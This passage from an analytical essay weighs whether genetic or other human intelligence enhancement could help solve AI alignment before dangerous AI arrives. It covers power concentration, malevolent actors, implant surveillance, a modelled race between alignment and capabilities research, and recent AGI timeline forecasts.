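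niplav expects that any attempt to give humans superintelligence would most likely enhance a small group. They might become drunk with power. They might also learn things about the world that undermined the beliefs their values rested on, as happens to some believers who lose their faith and no longer know what to live for. niplav still considers superintelligent humans less dangerous than superintelligent machines.

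A much smaller gain could also change who holds power if only the rich could afford it. Suppose the children of the richest tenth started with the same distribution of IQ scores as other children and then gained 15 points. About 2.3% of them would have IQs above 145, compared with 0.13% of the others, so they would make up about 65% of everyone above that level. With a gain of 30 points, they would make up 93%.

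At present, ability helps people from families without power to gain it. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the fathers of elected Swedish councillors had almost the same spread of incomes as the rest of the population. They call this an inclusive meritocracy, meaning that parties choose able people and find them in every class. If rich parents could buy ability, parties that still chose the ablest candidates could end up with mostly rich ones. Enhancement could also help families keep control of companies, by giving heirs who inherit shares more of the ability needed to run them. In Adams's data, men running companies that they or their relatives had founded scored about half a standard deviation lower in intelligence than the chief executives of non-family companies.

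Althaus and Baumann likewise worry in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that people who are already dominant could use genetic enhancement to cement their power.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that intelligence gives people power, and he thinks this is mostly good because people generally use power to meet their own needs, help those they love and invent things that help others, although they also sell harmful products such as cigarettes and leaded petrol. If intelligence enhancement is widely available, he expects the majority to keep wrongdoers in check. A richer and more capable society could also spend more on monitoring dangerous projects.

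He supports this with the reversal test, an argument he takes from Bostrom. If humanity would not be safer with everyone less intelligent, then a higher level of intelligence would probably be better, since it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. The test is a good challenge to anyone who thinks intelligence is simply dangerous. But the present level might be special because courts, tax offices and police forces have adapted to the people they deal with now, and a sudden change could disrupt them. A slow rise shared by everyone is therefore much safer than a large gain for a few.

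### Malevolent people

Wide access would also enhance some people who enjoy hurting others. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of some or all of Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They think such people may already be over-represented among political, military and business leaders, because they crave power and their ruthlessness can help them get it.

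Althaus and Baumann expect people genetically enhanced to have extraordinary intelligence to be over-represented in powerful positions too. They conclude that the risks from extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefits. Given the Swedish evidence, a modest gain in intelligence would probably do little to help a psychopath become a dictator. An existing dictator might gain more, since he could plan better and detect more plots against him.

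The historical evidence has weaknesses. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the worst atrocities better than leaders' personalities do. Althaus and Baumann also admit that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Even so, one person's character probably matters more in a dictatorship, where fewer people can stop him.

One proposal is to discard embryos whose genetic scores for malevolent traits are above roughly the 99th percentile. This would barely change the average personality, and because the traits tend to share genetic causes, selecting against one should reduce the others. But today's scores predict these traits too weakly for this to achieve much. If a score had a correlation of 0.1 with malevolence, discarding the top 1% of embryos by score would remove only about 2% of the people who would have been in the most malevolent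 1%.

Their other proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that a clever liar could not fool, and to use them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. These would be more useful, if anyone could make them, but they would also have to work on people far cleverer than their designers.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

A malevolent person who could build a weapon might not need high office to kill many people. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate their 2008 argument that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good, and that technology increasingly lets small groups kill millions. Improving people's thinking would speed up the development of that technology. Since a large population will always contain a few people who want to kill with it, Persson and Savulescu want to use drugs, genetic changes or other biological treatments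 to make people more moral.

Raising everyone's intelligence could greatly increase the number of people both able and willing to build a dangerous weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that building one takes an IQ of 160, and that one person in 100,000 would use it, regardless of intelligence. About 250,000 people worldwide are clever enough to build it, so two or three of them would be willing to use it. If everyone gained 30 points, about 180 million people would be clever enough, and 1,800 of them would be willing. The number of people able to work on defences would grow by the same factor, but they might have to stop every attack.

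Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same premise. He argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing him takes a surgeon who knows where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to pile up nuclear material that melts down than to build a reactor that produces useful power. He therefore expects extra intelligence to help people do good more than it helps them do harm, especially when they get only one attempt.

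They disagree because they assume different things about what now prevents disasters. If anyone could already cause one, extra intelligence would add little to the danger and a lot to our defences. But if only a shortage of skill holds attackers back, enhancement would remove that protection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, it hurt nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, but purer sarin would probably have killed many more. For weapons like these, Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that greater ability would add to the danger.

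Benson-Tilsen's argument works better for problems where people can already fail without greater intelligence, such as building a superintelligence. Even there, greater ability could also help people build a dangerous system sooner.

The philosopher John Harris replies differently in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, arguing that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. This is plausible for some wrongdoing, since many racists hold false beliefs that clearer thinking might correct, but less plausible for a sadist, who may understand his victim's pain perfectly well. Harris also regards cognitive enhancement as our best defense against disaster, according to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate.

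Putting moral enhancement first would also be hard in practice. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese discuss Harris's worry that putting it first would delay life-saving progress, and add that this would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself. No treatment yet reliably makes people good, and finding one would take a lot of research. One candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and trust, but in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders.

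An effective treatment would still have to reach the few people who least wanted it. A voluntary programme would miss them, and a compulsory one would let a government alter its citizens' motives.

### Implants and repressive governments

Brain implants could give a government that kind of control without making anyone more intelligent. niplav points to a 2020 essay that treats brain-computer interfaces as a risk factor for a stable worldwide totalitarian regime.

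Repressive governments have trouble finding out what people really think. In the 1980s the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, yet the regime still fell in 1989. Informers can lie or sympathise with the people they watch, and citizens can hide their opinions until enough others are protesting. An implant that recognised hostility to the government would find opponents before they had found one another. One that could also stimulate the brain might weaken their wish to resist. Such a device would not need to be very accurate, because a brutal government might be willing to wrongly accuse 1% of the population, which in a country of 16 million would be 160,000 people.

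No existing device comes close to this, and decoders usually need the user's help. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to. Each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner. Volunteers could also defeat the decoder by silently telling a different story. A prisoner could do the same, but his jailers could punish him for it. Later decoders may also need less cooperation.

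The danger would grow if implants also helped people at work. Few would volunteer for a government monitoring device, but many might accept a useful implant, and the government could then demand the data from the manufacturer. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. A law like this could stop companies and democratic governments from misusing implants, but a dictator could ignore it. Implants that send nothing to a central server and that the wearer can switch off would offer better protection.

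### Keeping a research group in check

The plan to have enhanced researchers solve alignment deliberately gives a small group a large advantage, at least at first. Most of their power would come from what they were building, since they would have no army and little money. If they designed a superintelligence, they might be able to decide whom it obeyed. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on careful selection, slow enhancement and a good institution to prevent this.

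If checks on people's power depend on rough equality, enhancement should be slow, with each round small enough that colleagues who have not yet had it can follow the work of those who have. Programs could also vet candidates as governments vet people who handle state secrets. Althaus and Baumann describe investigators interviewing a candidate's former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, reviewing medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes using a polygraph. Such vetting would be too intrusive for most jobs, but it seems reasonable for someone who might design a superintelligence.

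The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent because it gathered some of the most capable people alive to build the atomic bomb. They did not seize power. The government owned the uranium plants, the bombs and the aircraft, and no group of physicists could have done much without them. But vetting did not prevent leaks. Klaus Fuchs, whom British security had cleared, and Theodore Hall, who joined at 18, separately passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Both later said they had acted on principle. An institution for enhanced researchers could likewise keep control of all its computers and still have its AI design leaked by one member who thought someone else should have it.

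## Whether alignment research would gain more than AI development

Even an institution that never leaked would employ only a few enhanced people. If anyone could buy enhancement, many other enhanced people would work for AI companies, and some might invent the methods that alignment researchers fear.

Benson-Tilsen has listed every way he could think of that enhancement might make an AGI catastrophe more likely. He still supports enhancement and doesn't believe many of the items on his list, though some worry him. He assumes that anyone can get the treatment, because restricting it would be unfair and difficult, and because the assumption makes his own position harder to defend.

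People usually judge such cases by the principle of differential technological development, which is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Enhancement is hard to classify under this principle because it would speed up both kinds of technology.

### A race with two speeds

Suppose that, at present levels of ability, researchers need *A* years to solve alignment and developers need *C* years to build an AI system dangerous enough to kill everyone. Enhancement makes alignment work *a* times as fast and AI development *c* times as fast, so the two projects take *A*/*a* and *C*/*c* years. Alignment comes first only if

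*a*/*c* > *A*/*C*

If *A* is 60 and *C* is 20, alignment has to gain more than three times as much as AI development.

| Alignment speed-up | AI speed-up | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 years | 20 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 30 years | 10 years |
| 4 times | 2 times | 15 years | 10 years |
| 7 times | 2 times | 8.6 years | 10 years |
| 4 times | None | 15 years | 20 years |

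If both speeds double, alignment is solved 20 years too late instead of 40, and everyone dies ten years sooner. In the last row, only alignment researchers speed up, and a fourfold gain is enough to solve alignment in time. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance a small, chosen group.

The requirement gets stricter the later enhancement starts to help. If it starts to help after *t* years, the ratio *a*/*c* has to exceed (*A* − *t*)/(*C* − *t*), which in this example is five when *t* is ten.

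Nobody knows *A* or *C*, so a gain too small for alignment to come first in the example might still be valuable. Suppose that *A*/*C* is between ½ and 8, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling of that range. If alignment research and AI development speed up equally, alignment has a 25% chance of coming first. That chance rises to 50% if alignment research speeds up twice as much as AI development, and falls to zero if it speeds up half as much.

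Laws could also change the result. Halving the speed of AI development would reduce the required advantage from three to one and a half, and a complete halt would suspend the race while it lasted. However, Benson-Tilsen points out that an aligned AI is still an AI, so building one would probably require many of the same advances as building a dangerous one. A finished theory of alignment would help only if the people with the most powerful systems used it.

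### Near-term and exploratory research

Benson-Tilsen describes capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, as a spectrum from Red to Blue. Red, or near-term, research applies far more money and computing power to methods that already work. Blue, or exploratory, research looks for new ideas and may need little more than an ordinary computer and colleagues to discuss ideas with. He thinks near-term research is more likely to set off runaway AI self-improvement at any given moment, while exploratory research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

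Cleverer people speed up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and enhancement makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If researchers could think ten times as fast, near-term research that spends half its time waiting for chips and training runs would go only 1.8 times as fast. Alignment research, if it is 90% thinking, would go 5.3 times as fast. Its speedup would be 2.9 times as large, almost enough to win the race in the example. But exploratory research may also be 90% thinking, in which case it would gain as much as alignment.

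This matters because enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do research. If AGI still doesn't exist by then, and no law has held it back, the most likely reason is that near-term methods were not good enough and developers lacked ideas. Enhanced people would then enter the field when it most needed new ideas.

Near-term research could also speed up in less direct ways. It has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people, and it attracts more investment as its products become more useful. Companies might rush to finish developing AI before enhanced people could replace or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival had enhancement and would not share it. Either response would accelerate AI development years before any enhanced children were old enough to work.

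### What each field could do with more talent

Benson-Tilsen's strongest reason for worry is that capabilities research makes better use of extra people than alignment research does. Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly, try many fixes at once and quickly find out which ones work. Their ideas also combine well, since a new training method may improve a dozen existing designs. Advances in computer hardware, neuroscience and mathematics often help too, because they are more likely to help someone build some kind of mind than a safe one.

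He argues that the most important alignment problems barely show up until AGI exists, so researchers learn less from experiments. Progress often means discovering why a whole class of solutions can't work. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that several natural kinds of argument can't settle it, and anyone who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years on a hopeless approach. He isn't sure the history of P versus NP quite fits his comparison. If alignment is like this, each researcher has to absorb what came before, and a thousand newcomers would often duplicate one another's work. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and other traits that a higher IQ might not bring, which fits critics' fear that people would become more capable but not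 wiser.

The same lack of feedback is also a reason to think that intelligence matters more for alignment than for AI development. People who can easily test their ideas can succeed without understanding why those ideas work. A failed attempt at AGI is usually a program that does nothing interesting, so developers can keep trying until one succeeds. If alignment researchers can't do this, they have to rely on careful thought alone, so Benson-Tilsen expects extra intelligence to help them more.

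One of the two arguments concerns how badly alignment needs very able people, and the other concerns how quickly they would make progress. A field can badly need such people and still progress slowly with them. Whether alignment research would gain more than AI development depends partly on how much researchers can learn about strong AI systems from weak ones. If they can learn a lot, alignment starts to resemble capabilities research and can use ordinary talent just as well. *A* would then be smaller, and there would be less need for enhancement.

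### More clever people, or more geniuses?

A small rise in average intelligence greatly increases the number of people at the top. If everyone gained one standard deviation (SD), everyone now between one and two SDs above the mean would pass the current two-SD mark, and the share of people above it would rise sevenfold, from 2.3% to 15.9%. The factor is much larger at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Share above it now | Share after everyone gains one SD | Increase |
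|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 times |
| +3 SD | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 times |
| +4 SD | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 times |
| +5 SD | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 times |
| +6 SD | 0.0000001% | 0.00003% | 290 times |

These figures could make enhancement look very good for alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment benefits most from extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from those who are merely very bright. If progress in alignment is proportional to the number of people more than four SDs above the current mean, and progress in AI development to the number more than two above it, then a gain of one SD for everyone would speed up alignment 43 times and AI development seven times. The ratio between these is about six, double what the example requires.

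The advantage shrinks under more realistic assumptions. When people duplicate work, progress grows more slowly than the number of people. If it grows with the square root of that number, the speed-ups fall to 6.5 and 2.6, and their ratio falls to 2.5, which is no longer enough. Exploratory capabilities research also depends on people above four SDs, so it would gain about as much as alignment. If alignment needs people at seven SDs, the target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a one-SD gain for everyone would produce only about eight of them worldwide, along with more than a billion people clever enough to be useful to an AI company.

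So a programme that produced a few extremely able people would probably favour alignment more than one that made everybody somewhat brighter. But the second kind is easier to achieve, and much easier to win public support for.

### What would enhanced people choose to work on?

Most enhanced people could go to AI companies without alignment research falling further behind capabilities research. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 99,000 capabilities researchers, and 5,000 enhanced newcomers each do as much as ten ordinary researchers. If 1% of the newcomers choose alignment, the same share as among existing researchers, both fields become 1.5 times as productive. If 10% choose it, alignment becomes six times as productive and capabilities research only 1.45 times, so alignment's productivity relative to capabilities research rises about fourfold. Alignment grows faster than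 capabilities research whenever enhanced people choose it more often than today's researchers do, because a small field needs fewer recruits to double in size.

Benson-Tilsen gives some reasons to expect this. He expects abler people to grasp the danger from AI quickly, just as someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight can look at the first thousand cases of a new disease and tell at once how soon it will become dangerous. Their opinion might also sway AI researchers, who can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology. That would be harder if almost everyone who was obviously smarter and better informed than the researchers believed the work was too dangerous to continue.

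AI development could instead gain more. It pays very well and offers the technical, ambitious puzzles that many clever people enjoy, whereas society rarely rewards work whose benefits are distant and shared by everybody. Benson-Tilsen notes that talented people are still joining AI companies after years of public warnings. He also suspects that the first parents to enhance their children would be unusually confident, fond of technology and hostile to regulation, and might pass these attitudes on.

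A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's list infers from the behavior of the most able people that intelligence does little for strategic competence, by which he means noticing what matters most and acting on it. By the usual estimate, 11 million people have IQs above 145, though the true number may be nearer one million if the world average is 90. Almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Ten years ago one could say they had never thought about it, but that excuse is much weaker now. If he is right, enhancement could create harder strategic problems without making people any better at solving them.

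This is a serious objection, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and half of them have IQs above 145. Those 500 would be only one in 22,000 of the 11 million, so almost nobody in that group would work on alignment. Yet people in the group would be about 700 times as likely to do so as everyone else. To predict the effect of enhancement, we would need to know whether the most able people *within AI* are more likely than their colleagues to choose safety work, and the commenter offers no figures on that.

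Benson-Tilsen says he is still thinking about how enhancement would affect strategic competence. He tentatively suggests that such competence requires high intelligence and other rare traits, so more intelligence would still help people who have those traits. That is plausible, but it implies that most enhanced people would not have them. They would choose careers much as clever people do now, based on their interests, the pay and what their friends are doing.

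### Would abundance weaken the motive?

Enhancement might also slow AI development if very able people supplied the cures and cheap energy that the public hopes to get from AGI. Benson-Tilsen adds that a richer society has more time to think about the long term and more money for watchdogs. He points to the past few centuries, when growing wealth accompanied better health, more liberty and less war.

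But people also developed nuclear weapons and AI during the same centuries. Rich societies can afford both oversight bodies and enormous data centres, and so far they have spent far more on the data centres.

An abundance of human geniuses would also do little to dissuade developers who expect AI to be cheaper, quicker and easier to control. An enhanced researcher takes 25 years to raise and educate, and then needs a salary and time to sleep. A company that could instead run ten thousand copies of an AI system would still want to, however many geniuses it could hire. Their abundance might even make AI more attractive if they commanded high wages.

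Benson-Tilsen's best reply is that enhancement could help persuade voters, rather than companies, to support a strict worldwide ban on AGI. People who propose such a ban are soon told that it would condemn people to die of cancers that AI could have cured. They could answer that enhancement is a slower and safer way to get the same cures. This might persuade many people, though perhaps not those who already have cancer. It would work only if the alternative looked credible, so enhanced people would probably have to cure a disease first.

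### Why regulation might fall behind

Enhancing human intelligence would not necessarily speed up the passage of laws to restrain AI. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger but lack time and staff. Politicians have to make time for the subject alongside their other work, get used to an alarming idea and then negotiate. If enhancement works only on embryos, nearly all voters and ministers would remain unenhanced for decades. Meanwhile, AI companies could hire enhanced engineers and lobbyists.

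Benson-Tilsen worries that there may be a threshold beyond which control fails. Tax authorities and film studios have long struggled to keep up with people who find new ways to evade taxes or copy films. If AI researchers became moderately better at avoiding the rules, they might go from mostly obeying them to mostly ignoring them. Near-term research would remain easier to police than exploratory research, because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Exploratory research is hard even to define in law, and enhancement would probably speed it up more than near-term research.

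Enhancement could also cause political conflicts that draw attention away from AI. Countries that ban it might quarrel with those that allow it, just when they need to agree on an AGI treaty. A country willing to defy international rules on enhancement might also defy those on AI.

Regulators could also hire enhanced people. A few exceptional engineers might find better ways to detect secret training runs or check that a rival was keeping its promises, and every government could use the same method. Enhancement would help with these design problems, but it would not shorten delays caused by parliamentary schedules.

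### What the reversal test can settle

Many people would conclude from these arguments that we should leave human intelligence as it is. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that such judgements often come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They describe a study that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred the combination they already had, as did 58% of those with unreliable service. Only about 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

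Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. Anyone who thinks that raising and lowering intelligence would both have bad consequences has to explain why the present level would be the best.

Benson-Tilsen begins applying the test to AI by claiming that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the risk. This claim is the weak point of his argument. In the example with two speeds, halving the speed of both projects would delay dangerous AI from 20 years to 40. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive before alignment is solved can consistently say that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI, at least for a while. That person passes the test because they aren't claiming that the present level of intelligence is best.

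He might still not want people to become less intelligent, because they also need intelligence to cure diseases and grow food. Bostrom and Ord ask about the overall consequences, and their argument is much stronger on that broader question. They imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Almost everyone would accept the therapy. If the poison later disappeared and people started to become cleverer than they were originally, almost nobody would put it back. Bostrom and Ord argue that we should therefore also be willing to use the therapy if there had never been any poison. Lead in petrol is a similar case from real life. It harmed children's brains for decades, and hardly anyone who fears AI wants it back in the fuel.

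Benson-Tilsen also lists the reply that institutions have adapted to people's present ability, so a rapid change could weaken whatever control governments have over dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar argument about the harms of transition by saying that these happen only once, whereas the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. Their answer works well for problems such as outdated school curricula and tax codes, but it fails if people build a misaligned superintelligence during the transition, because nobody would be left to benefit.

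However, the strength of this reply depends on how well our present institutions work. It would be foolish to risk disrupting governments if they could already keep AI development under control, but there is less to lose if they are failing anyway.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. It would be surprising if an average IQ of 100 were safer than both 97 and 103, but much less surprising if the safest average were somewhere between 100 and 205. A programme that aimed for 205 could therefore overshoot it.

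## Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Overshooting is a distant worry, because embryo enhancement would take a long time to have any effect on AI. Somebody has to develop a method, and the enhanced children then have to grow up and spend years doing research. Enhancement can help with alignment only if all of this happens before anyone builds an AI system that could kill everyone.

### A timetable for enhanced children

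Beren Millidge thinks the genetic method would take 15 to 30 years to become widely usable. The resulting children would need at least another 20 years before they contributed much to science, and then more time to solve a problem like alignment. He puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more, even at full speed. This is partly because biotechnology discoveries often take years or decades to reach patients, while an AI company can release a new model within days.

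Tsvi Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could have strong genetic enhancement technically working in 5 to 10 years. His estimate sounds far more optimistic than Millidge's, but it ends when a clinic could first use the method, before any child exists, while Millidge's runs until the children are working adults. Both timelines in the table start at the end of 2026 and allow five years for the research, which is short given that Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to take years or decades.

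| Stage | Starting from Benson-Tilsen's guess | Starting from Millidge's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Method ready | 2031–2036 | 2041–2056 |
| First children born | 2032–2037 | 2042–2057 |
| First children turn 20 | 2052–2057 | 2062–2077 |
| Five years of research done | 2057–2062 | 2067–2082 |

The two men's timetables differ by 10 to 20 years, and even the more hopeful one ends in the late 2050s. They differ partly because of scale. Millidge has in mind artificial wombs and millions of children, which a programme to produce a few thousand researchers wouldn't need.

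Benson-Tilsen's guess doesn't account for regulators. A reader who replied to him expected them to wait until a lightly modified generation had grown up healthy before allowing larger changes. That would take two childhoods instead of one, or about 50 years by the reader's admittedly wild guess. Scientists might avoid the wait by working in a small, advanced country with a relaxed government, such as Singapore. However, regulators would have a good reason to wait, since nobody can find out how a child turns out until the child grows up.

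Commercial demand may help, because many more parents want healthy children than want geniuses. The laboratory techniques for preventing disease and raising intelligence are almost the same, so the market for preventing disease could pay for much of the work. Precocious children could also save a few years. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had a doctorate from Harvard at 18.

Enhancing adults would avoid the 20 years it takes a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be quicker overall, because researchers would have to find a treatment by slow trial and error. If that took ten successive attempts of two or three years each, the search would last 20 to 30 years. He says he would probably drop his genetic work to join a Manhattan Project-scale programme for adults, which could try many treatments at once, but no such programme exists.

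### When forecasters expect AGI

The most alarming recent forecasts respond to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

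METR has doubts about its estimate because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, will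 arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates mainly by extending recent trends. If research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, but those estimates may be too high. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

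The group's forecasts have not been steady. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. Less than three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. The forecasters were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but their model may also be wrong about what happens next.

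The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. He finds that the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's figures widened from June to October 2026.

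Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, gave a median date of 2047.

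As of July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must do well on exams and programming problems, assemble a model car, and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human. Assembling the car requires a robot, so a system could be extremely dangerous without qualifying.

The wording of a survey question alone can shift forecasts of advanced AI by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

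| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | 50% by 2042 |
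| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2098 |

Of these groups, only the institute's panel gives genetic enhancement a good chance of arriving before AGI. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by the 80% makes AGI about 40% likely by 2050 and 60% likely by 2065. By those figures, researchers who finished in the late 2050s would have a roughly even chance of doing so before AGI arrived.

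But the panel has recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that the best AI system at the end of 2026 would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. This doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable.

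Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be more than 80% confident that it will. He thinks today's systems owe most of their skill to imitating what humans have written, and are still much worse than people at forming new ideas. He also expects AI to speed up programming more than the research that matters most. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. This result fits poorly with Benson-Tilsen's view that AI relies mostly on imitation, though it doesn't settle how close AGI is.

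### What a late solution is still worth

Even someone who expects enhancement to come too late might want to hurry it, in case AGI takes longer than expected. Suppose that in each year without AGI there is a constant chance *h* that it arrives. The chance that it has still not arrived after *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. If enhanced researchers solve alignment in year 40 instead of year 50, the earlier date saves everyone in the cases where AGI would have arrived in between. The chance of this is

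(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI after | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The 10% row supports Benson-Tilsen's case. Even someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive within seven years should believe that saving ten years cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Saving ten years is also realistic, since that is the smallest difference between Benson-Tilsen's timetable and Millidge's.

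The calculation assumes that AGI kills everyone if it arrives before the solution, and that the solution works. If AGI without a solution is fatal with probability *q*, and the solution works with probability *p*, the benefit shrinks to *p* × *q* times the figure in the table. With *q* at 50% and *p* at 30%, the benefit in the 5% row falls from 5.2 points to about 0.8, which is still equivalent to around 60 million lives in a world of eight billion. The calculation also assumes that enhancement does not affect how soon AGI arrives, which is doubtful if enhanced people can work for AI companies.

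A constant yearly chance is the least realistic assumption, and dropping it can help Benson-Tilsen's case. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI within four years, because present methods may be enough, but that if they turn out not to be, the chance falls to 3% a year. Moving the solution from year 40 to year 50 then costs

0.2 × (0.97^36 − 0.97^46)

or about 1.8 percentage points. Had the chance stayed as high as it was in the first four years, the cost would be practically zero. What matters is how likely AGI is to take several decades, and a forecaster who expects it in 2027 can still think that possible.

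Speeding up enhancement can make sense as a small part of the response to AI. Benson-Tilsen argues that this work is neglected because people who decide that AGI is coming soon choose quicker projects, leaving hardly anyone to work on enhancement. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third trying to speed up enhancement. This is a good argument for funding a few more laboratories, but it doesn't make enhancement likely to arrive before AGI.

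### Why the plan needs a halt

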